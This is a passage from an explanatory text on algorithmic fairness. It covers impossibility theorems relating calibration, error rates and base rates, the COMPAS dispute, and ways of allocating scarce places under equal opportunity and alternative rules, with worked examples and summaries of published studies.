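This is arithmetic, so it holds whether an algorithm or a committee makes the decisions. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50% and 20%, and the college's precision and true positive rate are both 80% in each group. From the first group, it accepts 400 of the 500 qualified people and 100 of the 500 unqualified ones, a false positive rate of 20%. From the second, it accepts 160 of the 200 qualified people and 40 of the 800 unqualified ones, a false positive rate of 5%. When base rates differ, the college cannot make all three measures equal across the groups.

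There is an exception if the college accepts no unqualified people. Precision is then 100% and the false positive rate is zero in both groups, whatever their base rates. The college may still refuse many people who would have graduated, so this doesn't require perfect prediction.

### What equal opportunity can be combined with

Equal opportunity fixes only the true positive rate. The college can still choose how many unqualified people to accept from each group, and it can use that choice to satisfy one more criterion. In the table below, the first group always has a true positive rate of 80%, a false positive rate of 20%, a precision of 80% and an acceptance rate of 50%. Each row shows what the college must do in the second group, whose base rate is 20%.

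| Criterion added to equal opportunity | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal precision | 80% | 5% | 80% | 20% |
| Equal false positive rates (equalized odds) | 80% | 20% | 50% | 32% |
| Equal acceptance rates (demographic parity) | 80% | 42.5% | 32% | 50% |

The last row matters for the argument over affirmative action because it shows that equal opportunity and demographic parity are logically compatible. The college can satisfy both by accepting more unqualified people from the group with the lower base rate, but each group's precision must then be proportional to its base rate. The college can satisfy any two rows together only if it accepts no unqualified people or gives qualified and unqualified people the same chance of acceptance.

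Whether a college can achieve the rates in a given row depends on its scores. For the first row, it has to identify the second group's qualified members well enough to accept only 40 of 800 unqualified people. In Population One, the policy that satisfies equal opportunity with the least loss to the college also equalizes precision. The college accepts all of group B's high scorers and half of group A's, chosen by lottery, so both groups have a true positive rate of 40% and a precision of 80%. The false positive rates still differ, at 15% in group A and about 7% in group B.

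### The dispute over COMPAS

Chouldechova developed her equation to explain a dispute over the risk tool COMPAS. ProPublica investigated the tool and objected that its error rates differed by race. Northpointe, the company that made it, replied that black and white defendants marked as high-risk were about equally likely to reoffend. Both claims were true. In the records of 6,150 defendants that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool with equal precision for both groups had to have at least one kind of error rate that differed between them.

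Base rates explain only part of the gap. Black defendants who did not reoffend were about twice as likely as white ones to be marked as high-risk. If precision and true positive rates had both been equal, the equation implies they would have been about 1.6 times as likely, which is the ratio of 51/49 to 39/61. Northpointe could have kept precision equal while narrowing the gap in false positive rates, or even eliminating it.

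That last option amounts to equal opportunity for release, since a false positive here is a harmless person marked as high-risk. But Chouldechova calculates that the tool would then have to miss about 70% of the black defendants who went on to reoffend. She suggests that it may be better to let precision differ between groups, for instance by using a different cutoff for each, and finds that even a small difference allows a wide range of error rates.

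### The theorem about scores

Kleinberg and colleagues prove a related result about scores instead of decisions. They consider three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within groups.
- Qualified people have the same average score in every group.
- Unqualified people have the same average score in every group.

The last two conditions apply the idea of equalized odds to scores. Kleinberg and colleagues show that all three can hold only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal across groups.

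The proof needs only two straight lines. Let y be the average score of qualified people and x that of unqualified people. If scores are calibrated, a group's scores add up to its number of qualified members. For example, 300 people with a score of 0.8 have a total score of 240, and 240 of them are qualified. Dividing by the size of the group gives

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

which is the same as

x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y)

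For Population One, this gives x = 1.5 × (1 − y) in group A and x = 0.67 × (1 − y) in group B. The other two conditions require both groups to have the same x and the same y, so they can hold only where the two lines cross. Because the lines have different slopes, they cross only once, at x = 0 and y = 1. At that point, every unqualified person scores 0 and every qualified person scores 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two lines are the same and the conditions no longer conflict.

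When base rates are equal, the three conditions can all hold, but they do not have to. Population Two has equal base rates and calibrated scores, yet qualified people's scores average 0.72 in group A and 0.52 in group B, because the college knows more about group A. The college could meet all three conditions by giving everyone a score of 0.5, but it would then learn nothing from the scores.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, May 2026) adds demographic parity to the comparison. It considers three requirements for a score: it has the same distribution in both groups, it has the same distribution among equally qualified people in both groups, and a given score means the same in both groups. When base rates differ, only a useless score can meet the first two, and only a perfect one can meet the last two. No score can meet the first and third, because a score with the same distribution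 and the same meaning in both groups would imply equal base rates.

All of these results restrict the scores, but an institution can still keep calibrated scores and then make decisions with equal error rates. The college does this in Population One when it accepts half of group A's high scorers by lottery, and Hardt and colleagues' adjustment for equalized odds also leaves the underlying score unchanged. The conflict is therefore most serious where the score itself is the product, as when a company sells risk scores to courts and judges decide how to use them.

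### Keeping calibration and one error rate

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, asked how much of equalized odds a company can keep if its scores must be calibrated within groups. They average the errors in the scores, where a score of 0.7 is an error of 0.3 for a qualified person and 0.7 for an unqualified one. They prove that when base rates differ between groups, the company can equalize one measure of error across them, such as the average error among qualified people (equal opportunity applied to scores) or a weighted sum of the two kinds of error. It cannot equalize two different measures unless prediction is perfect.

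Their method withholds information. The company finds the group with the lower error, picks a share α of its members at random and replaces their scores with the group's base rate. The scores stay calibrated, because a random sample of the group contains the same share of qualified people as the group does. The share is

α = (e₁ − e₂) / (e₀ − e₂)

where e₁ is the error of the worse-predicted group, e₂ that of the better-predicted group, and e₀ the error the better-predicted group would have if all its members received the base rate.

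In Population Two, the average error among qualified people is 0.276 in group A and 0.48 in group B. If everyone in group A scored 0.5, the group's average error would be 0.5. The formula gives an α of about 91%, so the college would have to ignore the records of about nine in ten members of group A, and nobody in group B would get a better score.

In Population One, the method fails altogether. Qualified members of group B score 0.5 on average. Even if the college ignored everything it knew about group A and gave each member the base rate of 0.6, qualified people would still score higher in group A than in group B.

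Pleiss and colleagues prove that no other calibrated method makes fewer errors, provided that the original scores are the best available. They find their own solution hard to accept, since it makes predictions worse for one group and decides by lottery whose information to discard. They tried it on three datasets:

- **Income:** They could equalize the average error for men and women who earned more than $50,000, but the difference between men and women who earned less grew.
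- **Heart disease:** They weighted missed cases three times as heavily as false alarms. The errors for middle-aged and older patients were already similar on this measure, so the scores needed little change.
- **Reoffending:** As in Population One, they could not equalize the average error for black and white defendants who did not reoffend, even by discarding all the information about one group.

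Pleiss and colleagues conclude that an institution may do better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to pursue a weak version of both. For COMPAS, they recommend collecting better data on the group with the higher error.

### An accounting identity for unfairness

The results so far say which criteria can hold exactly. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, study how large the remaining violations must be. They require only that a score be calibrated overall, meaning that of all the people with a score of 0.7, 70% are qualified when the groups are counted together. If one group is marked as group B, they show that

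imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × (B's share of the qualified − B's share of the unqualified)

Imbalance is the difference between the groups' average scores, taken separately among qualified and unqualified people. Miscalibration is the difference between the groups in the share of people with a given score who are qualified. Both are weighted sums, with more weight where there are more people and where both groups are well represented. The mean squared error measures inaccuracy. It is the average squared difference between each person's score and 1 if they are qualified, or 0 if they are not.

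In Population One, the mean squared error is 0.19. Group B makes up 40% of the qualified people and 60% of the unqualified ones, so the right-hand side is 0.19 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.038. The scores are calibrated within groups, so all of this must be imbalance:

| People | Average score in A | Average score in B | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.12 | −0.024 |
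| Unqualified | 0.45 | 0.33 | −0.12 | 0.12 | −0.014 |

Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget". An institution can trade one kind of unfairness for another, but it can shrink the budget only by predicting better or by working with groups whose base rates are closer. If the college gave everyone in Population One a score of 0.5, the imbalance would vanish, but the mean squared error would rise to 0.25 and the budget would grow in magnitude to −0.05, all of which would be miscalibration. If better records instead let the college give calibrated scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the budget would shrink to −0.018, and the difference among qualified people would fall from 0.20 to 0.075.

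This is why Elzayn and Goldin describe accuracy and fairness as complements, where many researchers see a trade-off. The identity also has a version for yes-or-no decisions, which shows the sources of the remaining unfairness under equal opportunity. When the college in Population One uses a lottery to equalize true positive rates and precision, the budget grows in size from −0.038 to −0.044, because the lottery discards information. Of the −0.044, only −0.004 comes from the difference in false positive rates. The other −0.040 comes from the people the college refuses: 51% of those in group A would have graduated, compared with 30% in group B.

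Greater accuracy does not always make predictions fairer, because it can widen differences between the groups that cancel out when summed. In Population Two, the budget is zero because the base rates are equal. Yet qualified people in group B score about 0.20 less on average than those in group A, while unqualified people in group B score about 0.20 more. If the college had started with equally poor information about both groups and then learned more about group A, its predictions would have become more accurate and the budget would have stayed at zero, but both differences would have grown. Elzayn and Goldin state that the sum is a net figure, and they take no position on whether such offsets are ethically acceptable. Someone who cares about equal opportunity should look at the difference among qualified people separately.

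Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on four standard datasets, including the COMPAS records. As they trained four kinds of model on more information about each person, the sum of imbalance and miscalibration shrank almost exactly as predicted. Common fairness methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another. They also tended to make predictions less accurate, which increased that sum. When the researchers penalized only the difference among people with a positive outcome, the difference among people with a negative outcome also shrank in some datasets. In the COMPAS data, where a positive outcome means reoffending, the difference among people who did not reoffend reversed direction.

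The conflict arises partly because the outcomes are yes-or-no. Suppose the college wants to predict a final mark anywhere between 0 and 1, but knows only whether it will be in the upper or the lower half, so it predicts 0.75 or 0.25. If one group has more people in the upper half but the groups are otherwise alike, these predictions are calibrated within groups, and people with the same final mark get the same prediction. Both conditions hold even though prediction is imperfect and the groups' average marks differ. Elzayn and Goldin use an example like this to show that the impossibility result does not automatically extend to outcomes measured on a scale. The result does hold under further assumptions, for instance if one group's share of people rises steadily with the mark and the predictions vary no more than the marks do.

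### Small tolerances and long checklists

Institutions rarely need exact equality. Suppose a college has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and 50% of the first group and 40% of the second are qualified. It accepts 350 qualified and 120 unqualified people from the first group, and 290 qualified and 120 unqualified people from the second. The true positive rates are 70% and 72.5%, the false positive rates are 24% and 20%, and the precision is about 74% and 71%. The groups differ by less than five percentage points on each of these three measures.

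Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, studied how common such cases are by counting the combinations of precision and error rates that Chouldechova's equation allows, in steps of one percentage point. The count rose from 3,640 with zero tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points. With a tolerance of five points, they found many combinations when base rates differed by up to ten points, and sometimes by up to 20. Combinations were most common when base rates were close to 50%.

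Kleinberg and colleagues had proved that approximate fairness also requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The two findings are compatible because the theorem describes what happens as the tolerance approaches zero, and a five-point tolerance is far from zero.

Bell and colleagues also examined real records from five sources, including school tests in Ukraine and loans in Taiwan. For each of 32 combinations of an outcome and a way of grouping people, they checked whether any list of people had a precision of 70% and nearly equal precision and error rates across groups. They found such a list for at least one list length in 29 of the 32 combinations. One of the three exceptions was a German test, where the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban students.

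This evidence is weaker than it appears because the researchers built their lists from people whose outcomes they already knew. It shows that a fair selection exists, but not that a model could find it in advance. Short lists also make it easier to keep the difference between groups within a fixed tolerance. In a set of diabetes records, 90% of women and 45% of men had a positive outcome, and the criteria could hold together only for lists of 5% to 10% of patients. A list of 5% with a precision of 70% includes about 6% of the people with the disease. At rates that low, a difference of a few percentage points can mean that one group's rate is several times the other's. An institution that gives out few places should therefore compare the ratio between groups' rates as well as the difference.

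Matsui Smola and Smola's main theorem is that no finite list of satisfied criteria can guarantee that two groups are treated alike, even if their base rates are equal. For example, a college might confirm that the same share of each group scores above 0.6 and above 0.7, while the shares above 0.65 still differ. The proof represents the difference between the groups' data as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each criterion measures how far the arrow extends in one direction, so any finite number of criteria leaves other directions in which the groups can differ undetected.

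The theorem is about the worst case. Matsui Smola and Smola also show that well-chosen criteria can leave little undetected. In the COMPAS data, the difference remaining after two criteria was too small to measure. But those two were the criteria that captured the most variation in the data, not familiar ones such as equal opportunity. Under the theorem, any difference between the groups' data also counts as potential unfairness. Hedden would reject that, because he considers the people in his two rooms to be treated perfectly fairly even though they have different coins.

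*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) describes a limit that applies even to a single fairness criterion. If outcomes are inherently harder to predict in one group, an institution that equalizes the average loss from errors across groups cannot reduce its overall loss below a certain level, however good its algorithm is.

### Choosing a criterion

Kleinberg and colleagues write that they do not intend to recommend how to resolve these conflicts. Their theorem does not favor critics of equal opportunity, because applying a single threshold to calibrated scores also leaves some criteria unsatisfied. It also does not show that an institution's particular error rates were unavoidable. A company in Northpointe's position can use the theorem to explain why there is some difference in error rates between groups, but it still has to justify the size of the difference and which group it disadvantages.

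The conflict matters only to someone who wants all the incompatible criteria. A lender that thinks people who would repay deserve equal chances, and people who would default have no claim to a loan, has no reason to equalize false positive rates. If its scores allow it, that lender can adopt equal opportunity and equal precision without giving up anything it values. A court is in a harder position, because both kinds of mistake can ruin someone's life. Matsui Smola and Smola similarly suggest that courts may have most reason to equalize error rates, and employers to equalize acceptance rates.

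Base rates can be mismeasured, and they can also change. Chouldechova cites national figures in which American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes, so many people recorded as not reoffending may have reoffended. If the police catch offenders from one group more often, recorded base rates can differ even where actual ones do not, and a comparison of error rates can mislead. *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning* (Somerstep, Ritov and Sun, 2024) shows that a policy that leads people to acquire skills can sometimes equalize actual base rates, which removes the conflict between the criteria.

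## Who gets the places when there are too few

When a college has only 200 places to divide between two groups, each extra place for one group comes from the other. The fairness rule determines the split, and equal opportunity sometimes gives a disadvantaged group more places than a quota would.

### A formula for each group's places

Three quantities determine how many places a group receives:

places = true positive rate × number of qualified members / precision

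Multiplying the share of a group's qualified members whom the college accepts by the number of qualified members gives the number of qualified members it accepts. Dividing that by precision gives the total number it accepts from the group. For the city applicants in the four-cell table, the total is 0.75 × 120 / 0.9 = 100.

Under equal opportunity, both groups have the same true positive rate. If they are also the same size, their numbers of qualified members are proportional to their base rates, so

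places for B / places for A = (base rate of B / precision in B) / (base rate of A / precision in A)

Demographic parity gives groups of equal size the same number of places. Equal opportunity gives group B more than that if and only if B's ratio of base rate to precision is higher than the other group's.

A low base rate reduces a group's places under equal opportunity, because the group has fewer qualified members. Low precision increases them, because the college uses more places for each qualified member it admits. A disadvantaged group may well have both, so which rule gives it more places depends on the case. The precision in the formula is the precision at the thresholds that equal opportunity sets, so the college has to work out those thresholds before it can compare the rules.

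### Two hundred places in two populations

Population One has groups with different base rates, and Population Two has groups with equal base rates but an information gap. Suppose the college has 200 places for the 1,000 people in each population, and holds a lottery among people who tie at the threshold.

| Population | Rule | Places for A | Places for B | True positive rate in A | True positive rate in B | Qualified people admitted |
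|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Single threshold | 150 | 50 | 40% | 20% | 160 |
| One | Equal opportunity | 120 | 80 | 32% | 32% | 160 |
| One | Demographic parity | 100 | 100 | 27% | 40% | 160 |
| Two | Single threshold | 200 | 0 | 64% | 0% | 160 |
| Two | Demographic parity | 100 | 100 | 36% | 24% | 150 |
| Two | Equal opportunity | 80 | 120 | 29% | 29% | 144 |

In Population One, 400 people share the top score of 0.8. The college can expect 160 of the 200 people it admits to be qualified, whichever 200 it picks from this group, so neither fairness rule lowers the expected number of qualified people admitted. Precision is 80% in both groups, so only the base rates affect how equal opportunity divides the places. Group B has fewer qualified members, so it gets fewer places than it would under demographic parity.

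Group-specific thresholds don't reduce the number of qualified people the college admits in this example, but a critic can still object that they give people with the same score different chances. Under the single threshold, someone with a score of 0.8 has a 50% chance of admission in either group. Under equal opportunity, the chance is 40% in group A and 80% in group B, and under demographic parity it is 33% in group A and 100% in group B.

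In Population Two, the order of the rules reverses. Base rates are equal, so how equal opportunity divides the places depends only on precision. The college needs 10 places to reach nine qualified people among group A's top scorers, but 15 places to reach nine among group B's. Demographic parity gives each group 100 places, which reach 90 qualified people in group A and 60 in group B. To equalize those numbers, the college has to move 20 places from group A to group B.

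Those 20 places go to people with a score of 0.6 instead of people with a score of 0.9, which someone who wants one standard for everyone will find hard to accept. But the single threshold gives the 250 qualified members of group B no chance, because the college always finds enough people in group A whom it can predict better. With unlimited places and a threshold of 0.5, the same qualified people had a 60% chance.

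### Why equal opportunity can exceed a quota

Bachmat and Livni Navon show that the result for Population Two holds more generally. They call an information gap "tail dominance" because one group has a larger share of its members above every cutoff in the upper part of the scale. They prove that if base rates are equal and scores are calibrated within groups, equal opportunity accepts at least as large a share of the group with fewer high scores as of the other group. This requires places to be scarce enough that both groups' thresholds lie in the range where the dominance holds.

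The proof compares people by their rank within their own group. If group A has tail dominance, then at every rank near the top, such as 80th, the person in group A scores at least as high as the person in group B. Group A's best 80 people therefore include at least as many qualified people as group B's best 80. In Population Two, group A's best 80 include 72 qualified people and group B's include 48. Group B can match group A only if it gets more places, and it needs 120 to reach 72 qualified people.

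Bachmat and Livni Navon also prove a version for larger gaps. If group A leads by at least some fixed amount at every relevant cutoff, equal opportunity must give group B strictly more places. Their lower bound on the difference grows as group B's threshold approaches zero, which happens when few people are qualified and the college can barely tell who in group B is qualified.

The price of fairness then has no upper limit. Suppose each group has 10,000 members, of whom 100 are qualified, and the college has 100 places. It can identify every qualified person in group A but knows nothing about the individuals in group B, so it gives everyone in group B a score of 0.01. Without a fairness rule, it admits 100 qualified people from group A. Equal opportunity requires it to give about 99 places to group B, of which about one goes to a qualified person on average, and about one place to a qualified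 person in group A. The number of qualified people admitted falls from 100 to about two. If only one person in 1,000 were qualified, with 100,000 people in each group, that number would average about 0.2.

Demographic parity cannot do this much damage when there are two groups of equal size. Each group gets half the places, so the college can still admit at least the top half of the people it would have taken from that group without any rule. That half includes at least half of the qualified people among them. In the extreme example, the college would give each group 50 places and still admit about 50 qualified people.

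### A defence from the theory of dividing goods

Equal opportunity has a justification when the number of places is fixed that it lacks when places are unlimited. Max-min fairness, a principle from research on dividing scarce goods, requires the division that makes the worst-off party as well off as possible. Bachmat and Livni Navon treat each group as a party and measure its benefit by the number of its qualified members who get a place, relative to the group's size.

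They prove that if base rates are equal and more places would always help each group, the max-min fair allocation is also the best allocation under equal opportunity. In Population Two, both rules give 80 places to group A and 120 to group B, so each group has 72 qualified recipients. Any other division would leave one group with fewer than 72.

This partly answers the objection that equal opportunity can harm one group without helping the other. If a college must fill 200 places and picks the best candidates within each group, every place it takes from one group goes to someone in the other.

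When base rates differ, max-min fairness and equal opportunity lead to different allocations. In Population One, max-min fairness gives each group 100 places and 80 qualified recipients, as demographic parity does. Equal opportunity gives more places to group A because it has more qualified members. Someone who defends equal opportunity as a way to help the worst-off group would therefore have to abandon it in Population One.

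### Alternatives with a limited price

Bachmat and Livni Navon propose two rules that cannot lose nearly everything. They adapt proportional fairness from the same research on dividing goods. For two groups of equal size, it maximizes the product

qualified recipients in A × qualified recipients in B

The product is zero if either group gets nothing, so the college must serve both. But doubling one group's number makes up for halving the other's, so the college does not have to make the numbers equal if that would lower the total too much. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that with two equal groups and calibrated scores, a college using proportional fairness always reaches at least half as many qualified recipients as it could without a rule. They also show that the rule combines the aims of staying close to max-min fairness and keeping the total high.

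Their other proposal, achievable equal opportunity, changes the denominator of the true positive rate. It leaves out qualified people whom the college could not have reached even by giving every place to their group. For each group, the rule equalizes

qualified recipients / qualified recipients if the group got every place

In Population Two, 200 places would reach 160 qualified people if they all went to group A and 120 if they all went to group B. The college equalizes the two ratios at about 53% by giving about 94 places to group A and 106 to group B. If there were enough places for everyone, the rule would be the same as ordinary equal opportunity.

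| Rule | Population Two: places for A and B | Qualified people admitted | Extreme example: places for A and B | Qualified people admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 200 and 0 | 160 | 100 and 0 | 100 |
| Demographic parity | 100 and 100 | 150 | 50 and 50 | about 50 |
| Proportional fairness | 100 and 100 | 150 | 50 and 50 | about 50 |
| Achievable equal opportunity | 94 and 106 | 148 | 50 and 50 | about 50 |
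| Equal opportunity | 80 and 120 | 144 | 1 and 99 | about 2 |

With m groups, achievable equal opportunity keeps at least 1/m of the best possible total. Bachmat and Livni Navon show that the share kept can be arbitrarily close to this minimum. In their example, everyone in one group is far more likely to be qualified than anyone in the others, and the college cannot distinguish people within a group. Under the rule, the college must then hold a lottery among everyone. The guarantee is more reassuring for two groups, where the college loses at most half of the best possible total, than for ten, where it could lose almost 90%.

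Achievable equal opportunity also weakens one of the main arguments for equal opportunity, that an institution should bear the consequences of knowing too little about a group. Suppose the college in Population Two lost its remaining information about group B and gave everyone there a score of 0.5. Ordinary equal opportunity would raise group B's places from 120 to about 129 to compensate. Achievable equal opportunity would leave them at 106, because the number of qualified people the college could reach in group B would also fall. About 53 qualified members of group B would get in, down from 64.

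Bachmat and Livni Navon also simulated populations where qualified people are rare. In one simulation, the variance of scores was ten times as high in one group as in the other, and there were places for 1% of people. In a population of 100,000, there would be 1,000 places and about 235 qualified people. Without a fairness rule, all the places went to the group with more varied scores, and about 16 qualified people got one. Proportional fairness split the places about evenly, and 13 qualified people got one. Equal opportunity gave the group with more varied scores slightly more than a quarter of the places, and 11 qualified people got one.

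The loss was smaller when there were places for 15% of people. Max-min fairness reduced the number of qualified recipients by about 8%, and proportional fairness reduced it by about 4%. But this simulation also used different score distributions, so it doesn't isolate the effect of having more places. Both simulations use invented scores, so they can't show how large information gaps are in practice.

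### When applicants withdraw or places are added

A rule for scarce places should also give sensible results when circumstances change. In *Paradoxes in Fair Machine Learning*, Gölz, Kahng and Procaccia (2019) tested equalized odds against three requirements from fair division research. A single threshold satisfies all three and admits as many qualified people as possible.

Equalized odds already gives many places to unqualified people in Population Two. With 200 places, it admits 100 people from each group, but only 120 of the 200 are qualified. The college can fill group B's 100 places with that group's top scorers, 60 of whom will be qualified. To match this, it must admit only 60 qualified people among the 100 from group A, although it could easily find 90.

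Resource monotonicity requires that nobody's chance falls when the number of places rises. A college that breaks this requirement could receive extra money for financial aid and then have to withdraw aid it had promised to a student. In Population Two, the college can reach 60 qualified entrants from group A by admitting either about 83 people with a score of 0.7 and 17 with a score of 0.1, or about 63 people with a score of 0.9 and 37 with a score of 0.1. If it switched from the first mix to the second when it gained ten more places, everyone with a score of 0.7 would lose their chance of admission.

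Gölz and colleagues prove that a college can always avoid this without further loss of qualified entrants if it chooses the mix carefully. Under equal opportunity, the college doesn't need to take such care, because it uses one threshold per group and additional places lower both.

A rule is consistent if, when some people leave with what they received, the others get the same results as before when the college applies the rule to them alone. If a consistent rule must also meet a fairness criterion, that criterion must hold within subgroups too. Suppose that in Population Two, the people with the top score in each group are all women and the rest are men. Under equal opportunity, the college admits 80 of the 100 women in group A and 120 of the 250 in group B. Qualified people overall have a 29% chance of admission in both groups, but qualified women have an 80% chance in group A and 48% in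 group B.

Gölz and colleagues prove that only one rule satisfies both equalized odds and consistency, which is to give everyone the same chance regardless of their score. The first half of their proof uses only equal true positive rates, so it applies to equal opportunity as well:

1. Suppose that a rule satisfies equal opportunity and consistency, and that t is the true positive rate in every group.
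2. Pick the people in one group who share a particular score above zero. Remove everyone else in that group, along with the places they received.
3. By consistency, the chances of everyone who remains stay the same. The true positive rate in the other groups is still t.
4. The chosen people now make up their whole group. They all have the same score and therefore the same chance of a place, so that chance is also their group's true positive rate.
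5. Equal opportunity requires this rate to be t. Because the choice of group and score was arbitrary, everyone with a score above zero has the same chance, t.

The second half of the proof repeats the argument with false positive rates so that it also covers people with a score of zero. Nobody in Population One or Population Two scores zero, so a college that wanted both equal opportunity and consistency would have to hold a lottery among all 1,000 people. It would admit 100 qualified people in either population, compared with 160 in Population One and 144 in Population Two under equal opportunity alone.

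Population monotonicity requires that nobody's chance of getting a place falls when other applicants withdraw and the number of places stays the same. In an example from Gölz and colleagues, a student turns down financial aid, and the college then has to reduce another student's aid to preserve equalized odds. They prove that no rule satisfying both equalized odds and population monotonicity can guarantee any fixed fraction, however small, of the number of qualified recipients possible under equalized odds alone.

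Equal opportunity can break this requirement too. Suppose the 200 people in group A with a score of 0.1 withdraw from Population Two. None of them would have got a place, but 20 of them were qualified, so they lowered group A's true positive rate. Without them, group A's rate is higher than group B's, and the college must move about four places to group B. The chance of admission for people in group A with a score of 0.9 falls from 80% to 76% because some of their competitors withdrew. Critics of equal opportunity had already objected that one group's standard should not depend on how weak another group's refused applicants are, and in this example an applicant could notice the effect.

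Demographic parity does worse here because group A would shrink to 300 of the 800 remaining applicants, and its places would fall from 100 to 75. Reserving a fixed 100 places for each group would avoid the problem, because that number does not depend on how many people apply. Reserved places and demographic parity therefore differ in practice, although formal models use demographic parity to represent reserved places.

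A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, suggested that equalized odds, equal opportunity and demographic parity were all bound to fail tests like these. The reviewer was partly right, because each criterion compares group averages, which change when people leave. The result is most worrying for institutions whose applicants withdraw after decisions have gone out, and matters less to a college that decides once, on a fixed list of applicants.

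Gölz and colleagues also tested equalized odds on 174,047 American credit scores from the same Federal Reserve source that Hardt and colleagues used. They varied the number of loans and counted the borrowers who would not default. Equalized odds reduced this number by less than 3.5%. Equal opportunity is a weaker requirement, so it cannot cause a larger reduction on these data. When the researchers added population monotonicity, even the most favourable estimate was close to the result of a pure lottery.

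Hardt and colleagues had found that equalized odds cost a lender almost 20% of its profit. The main reason for the difference is that they measured profit rather than the number of good borrowers who got loans. Their lender could choose how many loans to make, and lost several times as much from a default as it gained from a good loan. Even at a fixed number of loans, a small drop in the number of good borrowers can wipe out much of the profit. The credit data also limit the possible loss of good borrowers, because about 70% of people did not default and even a pure lottery would lose at most 30% of the good borrowers. A programme trying to find people with a rare condition could lose a much larger share of them.

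### The cost in four public programmes

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, measured the cost of equal true positive rates in programmes that have too few places. They had worked with public agencies on three of them:

- Johnson County in Kansas wanted to offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail. The researchers compared white and non-white residents.
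- San Jose in California could not inspect all of its 4,500 apartment buildings and similar properties every year. The researchers compared richer and poorer neighbourhoods.
- El Salvador's Ministry of Education wanted to help students at risk of dropping out. The researchers selected 10,000 students from about 300,000 in one region, and compared students who were unusually old for their school year with the rest.

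The fourth was a hypothetical programme to help 1,000 projects at risk of missing their funding goal on DonorsChoose, an American website where teachers raise money for classroom supplies. The researchers used public data from the site and compared schools by poverty level.

In these programmes, a qualified person is someone who needs the help, such as a student who would otherwise drop out. Rodolfa and colleagues compared groups' true positive rates because the most serious mistake is to miss someone in need. They measured the gap as the ratio of these rates. A ratio of false negative rates would be harder to interpret, because a programme with few places misses most people in need however well it predicts.

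For each programme, the researchers trained many models on past records. They used later records to find a threshold for each group that would equalize true positive rates across groups and fill exactly the available places. They then applied those thresholds to people from a still later period, as an agency would have to do. This is a harder test than choosing thresholds when those people's outcomes are already known.

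Before the adjustment, people in need had very unequal chances of getting a place. The true positive rate was about 50% higher for white residents than for non-white ones in Kansas, and the gap in El Salvador reached 250%. The adjustment greatly reduced these gaps. Precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any programme, too little to distinguish from chance. With the number of places fixed, a one-point change in precision changes the number of people in need who get a place by five in Kansas and the number of students in need who do by 100 in El Salvador.

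Rodolfa and colleagues tried a more complicated method, choosing the best model for each group separately and combining the results, but it did no better. In Kansas, it worked less well for Hispanic residents, who made up only about 11% of the population. The researchers think the method overestimated models that happened to do well on a small group, and so gave that group too few places.

They suggest two conditions under which equal opportunity could cost more. One is a large information gap, which agrees with the results of Bachmat and Livni Navon. The other is having more places. When places are scarce, the threshold is high and there are many people in need just above and just below it, so the programme can exchange a few people between groups without losing much. With more places, it would have to make larger changes. The two invented populations suggest that this depends on why the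 groups differ:

| Population | Qualified people lost under equal opportunity with 200 places | With 400 places |
|---|---|---|
| One: different base rates | 0 of 160 | 48 of 320 (15%) |
| Two: information gap | 16 of 160 (10%) | 13 of 290 (about 5%) |

The result in Population One is what Rodolfa and colleagues expect. With 400 places, a college with a single threshold admits everyone who scores 0.8, and equal opportunity makes it replace 96 of these people from group A with people from group B who score 0.3. The loss falls in Population Two because a college with 400 places runs out of good candidates from group A and gives 100 places to group B even without a fairness rule, so equal opportunity requires fewer changes.

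In Kansas, precision stayed about the same for every number of places the researchers tried. Their study is good evidence that real programmes can achieve equal opportunity with almost no loss of precision, but four programmes are too few to show how often this happens. The models in all four also predicted well enough to be useful. An agency can run the same test on its own past records before deciding whether the loss of precision is too large.

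### Paying for information instead of moving thresholds

When the problem comes from missing information, an institution can also spend part of its budget on finding out more. In *Fair Allocation through Selective Information Acquisition*, Cai, Gaebler and colleagues (2020) study a lender that pays for loans and extra screening from the same budget, so spending more on screening leaves less for loans.

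They illustrate the choice with 13 applicants and a budget of $2,000. A loan costs $400 to provide, and screening an applicant costs $50. Five applicants have full credit histories, and a loan to any of them is worth $750 to society. The other eight have no formal credit history. A loan to one of them is equally likely to be worth $1,000 or nothing, an average of $500, and screening would reveal which.

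| Strategy | Spending on screening | Loans | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | $0 | 5, all to people with credit histories | $3,750 |
| Screen the eight people without credit histories | $400 | about 4, all to people without credit histories | $4,000 |

Screening is worth its cost here, even though the lender makes fewer loans. It also reverses which group gets the loans. Without screening, a lender that wanted to include people without credit histories would have to replace loans worth $750 with loans worth $500.

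Cai and colleagues developed an algorithm to choose whom to screen. For each set of thresholds, it finds the best people to screen within the budget, and it then picks the best combination. It generally favours people near the threshold, because new information about them is most likely to change whether they get a loan. The lender needs to know in advance how informative screening tends to be, which it could learn by screening a small random sample.

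The researchers let the lender set a minimum total benefit for a disadvantaged group. They do not require equal error rates, because earlier work had shown that this requirement can harm the groups it is meant to protect. Setting a minimum is closer to affirmative action than to equal opportunity, since the lender decides openly how much the group should receive.

They tested the method on a German dataset of 1,000 people. The disadvantaged group was the 28% who did not own their homes. Of these, 60% were creditworthy, compared with 74% of homeowners. The lender had $150,000, and each loan cost $1,000 and each screening $100. A repaid loan was worth $1,000 to society, and a default cost society $200. When at least $50,000 of the benefit had to go to people who did not own their homes, screening raised the total benefit by 17%, from $102,000 to $119,000.

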